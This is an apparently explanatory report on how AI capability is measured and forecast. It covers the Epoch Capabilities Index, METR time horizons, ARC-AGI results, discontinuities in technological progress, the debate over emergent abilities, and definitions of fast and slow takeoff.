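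How long a task takes people depends heavily on how well they know the job. When Kwa and colleagues used real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The AI models did about as well as expected from their time horizons if task length was measured by the contractors' times, but worse than expected if it was measured by the maintainers' times. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate a job, since most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score.

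Both measures have little data at the top of the scale. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues expect their method to overestimate how hard those benchmarks are. METR has the opposite problem, since the best models fail too few of its tasks.

Because long tasks are scarce, researchers can estimate a model's time horizon from its ECI. Ho and colleagues found that capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, and when Epoch launched the index, five ECI points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon. For the strongest models, these estimates extrapolate the relationship beyond the range where anyone has reliably measured it.

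Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from ECI with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from whose completion times are used, since METR's contractors took much longer than its maintainers. Messier work and the extrapolation itself could explain more of the gap. The comparison is good evidence against applying the inferred horizons directly to research inside a company, but it doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

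### Assuming one dimension and testing for it

ECI assumes that one dimension is enough to describe benchmark scores, while factor analysis can test how many are needed. If programming and image understanding were entirely unrelated abilities, ECI would still give every model one number, and the only sign of a problem would be a poor fit to the scores. A model that programmed very well but understood images poorly would get a high ECI if it had been tested mostly on programming and a low one if it had been tested mostly on images.

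The reasonably good fit is therefore reassuring, but it is easier to achieve with these data because they include both weak early models and the best recent ones. As in the earlier example of two pooled generations, a formula can explain much of the variance just by predicting that the recent models will score higher on every benchmark. Epoch's principal component analysis of the ECI data was a more direct test, and it found one large dimension and possibly a second.

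ECI has a practical advantage over G for tracking progress because its two fixed models keep the scale in place, apart from small shifts when new data arrive. On G, adding stronger models to the table lowers every other model's score.

A single capability scale is much harder to defend when it includes people as well as AI models. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI but not much better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can fit both results. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore gives each model and each group of people separate scores for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. The four-score version predicted test results left out of the fitting much better than a single index did,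 though some of the improvement probably comes from including people.

The four dimensions are much less certain than the improvement in prediction. Only 6% of the possible scores were available. Repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of dimensions when it made no extra assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. Even with those assumptions, four out of ten runs placed the groups of people differently.

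The time horizon assumes that a task's difficulty can be measured on one dimension, how long the task takes people. This works fairly well for METR's tasks, where the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variance in the models' success rates. But Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI can quickly do some things that would take people an extremely long time, and struggles with some simple spatial problems. An improvement in spatial reasoning could make a model much more useful but hardly change its time horizon.

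## Where present systems stand

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly caught up.

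A score of 174 is meaningful only relative to other scores. The scale defines the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 150, and Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 126. Today's leading models, at 174, are about as far ahead of GPT-5 as GPT-5 was ahead of GPT-4. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a 24-point lead multiplies the odds of success by about 11, so if GPT-5 gets half the tasks right, a model at 174 should get about 92% right.

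When Claude Fable 5 led the index in June 2026 with 162.5, its 90% interval ran from 159 to 166. If the latest scores are about as uncertain, a five-point lead is probably real, but a gap of one or two points could easily be noise.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines, show how far models have come on questions with definite answers. The best model got 8% right when Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Anthropic reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

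The two figures aren't fully comparable. Fable 5.2 had tools, and the models in the original paper didn't. Phan and colleagues had also removed questions that leading models of the time could answer, which lowered the early scores. Still, few people could answer many of these questions outside their own field, so 74% reflects expert knowledge in far more subjects than any one person masters. The exam doesn't test whether a model can find a good question.

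### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's puzzles now come in three versions. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of grid puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People can solve all of the games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

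| Test | Score | System |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, 2026 competition | 91% | Fields Model |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 competition | 73% | Tufa Labs |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 63% | GPT-6 Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the previous year's winner scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2. In the December 2026 competition results, four teams passed 85%. But ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the entries as purpose-built methods that run on a tight compute budget of $50 for 120 tasks. On Chollet's definition, any knowledge of the puzzles that the builders put into the programs counts as prior knowledge and lowers the systems' intelligence.

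GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, so its results are more informative, but they depend heavily on the harness. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Without these features, the model has to work out from its notes why it made its last move.

OpenAI had run into the same problem with an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem in graph theory, but did badly on these puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history fixed this. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the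 first.

The higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who remember why they made their last move. The standard harness has advantages for comparing models because it gives every developer's model the same form of memory. A chart that mixed the two scores would show a jump of 37 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra even though the model had not changed.

GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly, needing fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize observed it turning each game's mechanics into logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state of play. In the standard harness, the model scored 39% at medium reasoning effort for about $48,000 and 63% at maximum effort for about $26,000. The maximum-effort run cost less because the model solved the games in fewer moves.

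### METR's November 2026 update

In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues looked at what publicly available models can do that might speed up AI research.

The exponential trend continued on the tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. As with METR's other headline time horizons, the models would still fail at about half of such tasks.

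This is at the fast end of what at least one specialist expected. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, roughly a working week (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is inexact.

#### How reliable the top estimates are

The working-week figure is much less certain than the trend. METR mostly estimated how long people would take to do the new tasks, because timing them is expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

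The top estimates were already uncertain before the update. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower end, which is about 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than average, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92 hours.

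An error like this barely affects the doubling time because it multiplies every horizon by about the same amount. An error that grew with task length would distort the doubling time. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look too short, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

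The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates, from 228 tasks and 26 models, how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time people need to do it. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

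A model series that improved steadily would have passed through the flat stretch quickly and appeared to jump. Today's leading models are far beyond that stretch, so their recent doublings are probably closer to equal steps in difficulty. This is only an extrapolation for tasks that take a week or more, because Fithian's data contain few tasks that long.

#### The tests of judgement

Models fell short on judgement tasks such as designing evaluations for METR and grading philosophical arguments. On evaluation design, however, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

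These results are hard to turn into a trend, because verbal grades on a handful of tasks don't give a doubling time and people have to do the grading. Faisal reports that Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, said such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

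A likely reason for the weak results is that developers can't easily use reinforcement learning on such work. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing.

### An uneven profile

The leading models do some research work as well as the world's best specialists, while other work of theirs isn't good enough to use.

| Kind of work | Result | Can a program score it? |
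|---|---|---|
| Theoretical physics calculations | 49 of 50 correct (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes |
| Software | Tasks of about a working week (GPT-6 Astra) | Mostly |
| Games without instructions | 63% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes |
| Control of a simulated humanoid robot | 61 of 100 attempts succeeded (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Yes |
| Design of AI evaluations | None useful to METR | No |
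| Grading of philosophical arguments | Worse than people | No |

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day, and the model did them for less than $3 each on average. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors, but they turned out to be right. In mathematics, models now solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the cycle double cover conjecture. In both fields, though, people chose the problems and stated them precisely.

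Software is more complicated because results depend on how well specified the work is. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the time horizon on employees' real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, far below the horizons inferred from ECI scores. Models can therefore excel at well-specified software tasks and still be unreliable on short, everyday tasks at a large company.

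The robot result comes from *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, which gave language models ten tasks in a simulation. With only 100 attempts, a success rate of 61% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The test measures how well a general-purpose language model controls a robot, and systems built specially for robots may do better.

Whether a program can score the work explains much, but not all, of this pattern. Epoch AI found that progress has sped up since reasoning models arrived, mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train on automatic checks. But a simulation can also check automatically whether a robot has completed its task, and the best language model still failed 39 times out of 100. A lack of suitable training is a more likely explanation for those failures, because language models learn mostly from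 text, which contains little of the information a body needs to move and keep its balance.

### What one number hides

The ECI can't reveal a weakness that all models share. Suppose Epoch added a test of research judgement with a slope of 0.1, on which a model with an ECI of 174 scored 2% and all weaker models scored less. The calculation would attribute the low scores to the test's difficulty, which it would put at about 213, and leave the model's ECI at 174. The general factor has the same limitation because it depends only on differences between models.

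Models with equal scores can also have different strengths. Epoch found that earlier Claude models were stronger at software and weaker at the hardest mathematics than their index scores predicted, a pattern called "Claudiness". If this is still true, Fable 5.2 would be the better choice for many software projects and GPT-6.2 Astra for difficult proofs, although both score 174.

An average is especially misleading when a job needs several abilities at once. Suppose a research project has five steps, and a model has a 99% chance of doing each of four steps well but only a 10% chance of doing the fifth, choosing a good question. Its average over the steps is 81%, yet it completes only 9.6% of projects, since every step has to succeed. If its chance of choosing a good question rose to 50%, the average would rise by only eight points, to 89%, but the share of completed projects would jump to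 48%.

The same improvement is therefore small on one scale and fivefold on another. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) sees this problem in calling any new model a big leap or a small increment. The five-step example also suggests that a modest advance could have large effects if it improved an ability whose weakness keeps models from doing many jobs they could otherwise do.

### How the definitions rate these systems

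If general intelligence means a common factor, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are probably at or near the top among language models, because they lead an index that closely tracks the first component of benchmark scores. This ranking only compares models with one another and doesn't show whether any of them has general intelligence in an absolute sense.

**Universal intelligence** still can't be calculated, but ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what Legg and Hutter had in mind than an academic exam is, because the agent enters an unfamiliar environment and has to discover how to succeed. GPT-6 Astra's results are good evidence that it can do this in small, orderly games, but weaker evidence about the full range of environments in Legg and Hutter's formula. ARC Prize chose games that people can solve, and many simple environments wouldn't look like games.

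Within an ARC-AGI-3 game, GPT-6 Astra usually learns from fewer actions than a person. But Chollet's formula for **learning efficiency** also counts what the system brings to the task, and outsiders don't know how much of its training involved similar puzzles. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 means this test no longer detects a gap between the system and people, but gaps may remain in skills it doesn't cover.

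**Comparison with people** gives the most varied results. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra is at least an Expert in theoretical physics calculations, while METR's results place it or its contemporaries below skilled people at designing evaluations. The scale excludes physical tasks, so the models' trouble with robots doesn't affect their rating. A general rating of Competent, meaning at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, seems plausible, but no test has yet compared these models with skilled adults across a full list of such tasks.

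OpenAI uses a stricter standard, under which AGI must outperform people at most economically valuable work. In an October 2026 article on GPT-6 Astra, the news site EconoTimes notes that OpenAI published no result for the model on GDPval, the benchmark of professional tasks. It calls whether the model meets the standard an open question. Even a high GDPval score wouldn't settle that question, because a job involves more than separate tasks.

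Long-term memory storage matters a lot in the ten-ability scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much GPT-6 Astra still relies on its harness to preserve its reasoning between moves. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably count this as a workaround rather than memory.

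## What counts as a discontinuity

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 24 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than GPT-5, released fifteen months earlier. Whether that rise was sudden depends on the definition, because people use "sudden" for at least four patterns that look different on a graph of capability over time.

On a graph of scores over time, a fast rate is a steep straight line, and a rising rate is a curve that keeps getting steeper. A break in slope is a straight line that abruptly becomes steeper and stays that way. A step is a near-vertical rise at one date, after which the line returns to its old slope. In this invented example, four systems each gain 150 points in five years.

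| Year | Fast rate | Rising rate | Break in slope | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 130 |
| 4 | 120 | 100 | 90 | 140 |
| 5 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

A forecaster who extended the line through years 1 and 2 would be exactly right about the fast rate, but 100 points too low in year 5 for both the break in slope and the step. The error from the step stays constant afterwards because the old rate resumes, while the error from the break in slope grows every year.

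Writers on AI often conflate these patterns. The "takeoff" is their term for the period in which AI goes from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, notes that many use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably. The chapter treats speed and continuity as separate questions, since very rapid progress can follow a smooth curve and slow progress can include surprising jumps.

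Whether the rate of progress is rising also depends on the units. Exponential growth curves upwards on an ordinary axis but is a straight line on a logarithmic one, while super-exponential growth, whose percentage rate keeps rising, curves upwards on both. A smooth change of units can't remove a corner or a step, but it can make either look much larger or smaller. Because AI progress arrives in separate model releases, the record score always rises in steps when viewed closely, so it's only useful to ask whether there are steps if we also ask how big they are.

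### Measuring a step in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by a research group that studies the future of AI, measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100. It also calls a discontinuity robust if it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

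In the table above, the step adds 110 points in one year, when the earlier rate was 10 a year. That is 11 years of progress in one, or a ten-year discontinuity. The break in slope adds 60 points in year 4, which is only a five-year discontinuity. But sparse data can make a break in slope look like a step. If nobody had taken a measurement between years 3 and 5, the record would show a gain of 120 points in two years, and the break would also count as a ten-year discontinuity.

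By April 2020 the group had examined 38 historical trends. Of these, 20 had at least one step worth ten years or more, 15 had one worth at least 100 years, and 12 had a robust one that large. These shares are much higher than we should expect for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Across all the trends, large robust steps occurred about once per 1,000 years of data.

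One example is the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, which put the speed of short messages 2,085 years ahead of the earlier trend. Before then, messages between New York and London went by ship and took more than a week. The cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) points out that a ship would still have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words, so the cable may not have been progress on a measure that used longer messages.

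Nuclear weapons are another example, with a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Over roughly a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT had risen from about 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. But AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they produced explosions more cheaply, so explosive power per dollar may not have jumped.

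The size of a step also depends on how the analyst extends the old trend. If explosives had been quadrupling in power every thousand years, the rise from 2 to 4,500 equals about 5,600 years of progress at the old rate, which is close to AI Impacts' figure. It equals three million years if they had been gaining 1.5 units every thousand years. The SS *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But ship sizes had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity at a finite date, and Grace puts the *Great Eastern* only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

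Discontinuities and changes in the rate of progress often occur together. Grace counted 15 trends with a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, a ceramic discovered in 1987 raised the record temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a large discontinuity in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

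### What a ten-year step would mean for AI

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a jump equal to ten years of progress would require a single release to score about 140 points above the trend. Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by five points, or about four months of progress.

On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a gain of 140 points multiplies the odds of success by 1.2 million. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would be followed by one that succeeds more than half the time. A much smaller jump could still disrupt everyone's plans. A release 14 points above the trend, or one year's progress, would quadruple the odds of success on the same benchmark.

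The test is much easier to pass where progress has been slow. Grace reports that the tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres, before the Egyptian Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. At that average rate, a century of progress is 11 centimetres. Measuring a jump in years of past progress shows how badly a forecast based on the old trend would have failed, but it is a poor way to compare how much two jumps mattered.

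Neither of the two AI trends that AI Impacts examined contained a jump of ten or more years ahead of trend. Chess programs' Elo ratings rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, an important advance in image recognition in 2012, was also less than ten years ahead, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results for comparison.

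### Christiano's doubling test

AI Impacts' definition can be applied to any measure of technology. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that uses only world economic output. Under this test, which AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes, takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

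Output doubles in four years if it grows 19% a year, and in one year if it grows 100%. If annual growth rates were 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 100%, output would grow 2.6-fold in the four years before the final one, so takeoff would be slow. If they were 5%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 100%, output would grow by only 27% in the four years before the final one, so takeoff would be fast.

"Slow takeoff" is a misleading term. In an example from *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, AI can do any work that people do, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year. The table gives the numbers.

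| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and any ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. This is therefore a slow takeoff, even though annual growth rises from 2% to 100% in four years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" only for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries. The table also has no step or break in slope. AI output grows by the same factor every year, and only the total accelerates, because AI makes up a growing share of it.

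A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be almost unprecedented. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output for any doubling that took n years and had no earlier doubling within 4n years or less. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, and it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. The other case roughly coincides with the start of agriculture. The estimates for such distant periods are very rough.

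The same events can count as a discontinuity under one definition but not the other. If a laboratory built a model 140 ECI points above the trend and businesses took ten years to adopt it, AI Impacts would record a discontinuity, while the economy could easily meet Christiano's standard for a slow takeoff. The opposite could happen if AI improved smoothly while laws kept it out of most jobs, and governments then repealed those laws all at once.

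### Jumps that the measure creates

The chess program from the beginning of this report gains 400 Elo points a year, so its odds against a fixed opponent go from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000. Extending those odds in a straight line would make every year's progress look like a jump. The odds rise by 9 in the first year and by 90 in the second, which is ten years of progress at the first year's rate. They rise by 900 in the third, which is again ten years of progress at the previous year's rate. AI Impacts avoids this mistake by treating a trend as exponential where it looks exponential, which gives the same answer for Elo and odds.

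No such correction works for a measure that can become infinite, as the average time between failures does at 100% reliability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord compares this with a problem in physics. The equations Karl Schwarzschild published for a black hole in 1916 give an infinite value at its edge, and physicists took decades to establish that this came from the choice of coordinates and not from anything infinite there. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, as opposed to an essential one, which no change of coordinates removes.

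Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. If a model passed every task in METR's set, the curve METR fits to the results would give an infinite horizon, and so an infinite discontinuity, only because METR had run out of tasks hard enough to make the model fail. The model might still be unable to keep learning or to learn from a few examples, and another model might be far better at harder tasks of the same kind.

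Before that point, the opposite problem arises. Time horizons have recently been growing about tenfold a year, so a ten-year discontinuity would have to multiply the horizon by ten billion. This is practically impossible until the tasks run out, when a discontinuity on this measure becomes automatic.

### Emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about jumps and measures most directly over "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues used the term for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. On a graph of performance against model size or training compute, the score stays near chance until some threshold, then rises well above chance. Wei and colleagues listed 137 examples.

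One example is three-digit addition by models in the GPT-3 family. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, reports that a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about eight times as much compute.

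The horizontal axis in these graphs is scale, not time. The GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights took about 13 times as much compute to train as the one with 13 billion. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a 13-fold increase takes about a year and a half. An ability that emerges sharply with scale can therefore still take many months to arrive, unless a developer skips the sizes in between.

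#### The argument that the jumps are a mirage

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. To get a sum right, a model has to get every digit right. If each of L digits has the same independent chance p of being right, the chance that the whole answer is right is p to the power L. The same formula applies to a ten-step task that earns a point only if all ten steps are correct.

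| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Going from 0.50 to 0.70 per step hardly changes the final column, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 55 percentage points. On a test with 100 such tasks, the model at 0.50 would usually score zero and appear to have no ability.

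Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in a different way. Suppose a question has two options and successive models give the right one a probability of 0.45, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.55. If the score depends only on which option gets the higher probability, it goes from 0 to 1 between the second model and the third. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the right option, falls gradually from 0.30 to 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20.

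Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models. When they counted how many fragments of each answer were wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right, the sharp rise in arithmetic scores became gradual. When they used many more test questions, even the small models got some sums right. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That percentage would be less striking if most tasks used those two rules anyway.

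Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can reward the wrong thing. For example, 4,237 plus 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Wei and colleagues had already raised the possibility that exact matching makes gradual gains look like emergence, but they considered this explanation incomplete, partly because it doesn't account for why the individual steps improve when they do.

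Per-step accuracy is also questionable as the smooth, natural measure. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the errors, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99, a slightly smaller gain in points, cuts them to a tenth. Measured by error rate, the model did improve much more in the last row of the table than in the row before.

#### Evidence since 2023

Some later results fit Schaeffer and colleagues' account very well. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step problems. Final scores were near zero for models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and rose sharply above that. But a straight line fitted to the weaker models' scores predicted how the five best would do on every step except the last, which in some of the problems was a simple division. The likely explanation is that errors accumulate over the steps.

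Other jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tracked the pretraining loss of three models during training. Lower loss means a model predicts text better. On two multiple-choice exams, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain value, whether it was measured by accuracy, Brier score or the probability given to the right answer. But a curve that is flat up to a threshold and then climbs changes slope at the threshold, and its value does not necessarily jump there.

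Chance may explain part of the disagreement. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can end in two separate groups, one that has learned a skill and one that hasn't. As models get bigger, the share of successful runs rises smoothly. Suppose it is 10% for small models, 50% for medium ones and 90% for large ones. A developer who trains one model of each size may well see failure, failure and success, and conclude that the skill appears suddenly at the largest size. Berti and colleagues report that the two groups remain visible under a continuous measure, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the split.

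*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) connects such jumps with a change inside the network. Its experiments use Pythia, an existing family of small language models trained from ten random starting points at each size. Skills appeared abruptly, at unpredictable moments in training, when a network learned which earlier words to use for the task. This is good evidence that an abrupt change can be real. But the largest of these models had 410 million weights, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size, and nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a frontier model to see how much luck matters at that scale.

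Sun and Wang (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues describe, looked at thousands of models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. That doesn't rule out sharp transitions in individual models. If one family of models suddenly gains a skill at 5 billion weights, another at 10 billion and a third at 20 billion, the average over all of them rises gradually.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. This seems right, and it means that a jump on a pass-or-fail benchmark is weak evidence of a jump in the underlying ability until someone checks a measure that gives partial credit.

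### When all-or-nothing scoring is the right measure

A jump that is an artefact of the measure can still matter, because sometimes the all-or-nothing measure is the one people care about. A mathematical proof with one false step is invalid, and an intruder who gets through nine of a company's ten defences doesn't reach the data. For tasks like these, raising the success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.99 takes a system from usually failing to usually succeeding, even if performance on each step improves smoothly.

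The speed record for crossing the Atlantic shows the same kind of jump. Grace explains that aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster and flying further since 1903, but had no effect on the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 an aeroplane did this and crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, so sixteen years of gradual progress in speed appeared in the record all at once.

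Partial credit is the better measure when people can use incomplete work. A translation with nine good paragraphs out of ten saves the translator most of the effort. Partial credit is also better when the system or its user can catch mistakes along the way. Suppose a model gets each step right 80% of the time, notices half of its errors and retries those steps. Its chance of eventually getting a step right rises to 89%, and its chance of completing all ten rises from 11% to 31%. If it noticed every error and could keep trying, it would always complete all ten.

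Costs can create a threshold even where failure isn't a disaster. A company might earn $100 for each ten-step task its AI system completes and spend $150 clearing up after each failure. It would break even when the system succeeds 60% of the time, which takes an accuracy of about 95% per step. At 94% it would lose an average of $15 a task, and at 96% it would make $16, so it could go from rejecting the system to using it after a gain of two percentage points. Other companies have different costs and would switch at different times, which is one reason the economy as a whole might change more smoothly than any one business.

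Even a real jump in usefulness can be predictable from a smoother measure. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, put the speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic about 500 years ahead of its trend. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to get across at all, so Grace argues that anyone following the steady improvement of rockets could have predicted the jump. Accuracy per step could help predict jumps in AI in the same way. A model whose accuracy per step rises from 0.70 to 0.80 still fails the whole task about nine times out of ten, but it is much closer to the point where the overall success rate rises steeply.

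## Arguments for and against a sudden jump

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has two premises. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is one of those activities. Few people dispute that such a machine could design a better one. But this doesn't guarantee an explosion, because the gains could shrink fast enough that progress levels off. Suppose the first such machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and designs one that scores 110, but each later gain is half the one before. Each machine still designs a better one, but the scores run 110, 115, 117.5 and never reach 120.

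An explosion also requires that the gains don't shrink. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes a version of this assumption from the philosopher David Chalmers, the "proportionality thesis", which says that if the designers become more intelligent by some amount, the machines they can design become more intelligent by the same amount. With steps of 10%, the scores run 100, 110, 121, 133. Even then, the growth is sudden only if each round is short. With two-year rounds, the score reaches 161 after a decade, while with one-week rounds it grows 142-fold in a year.

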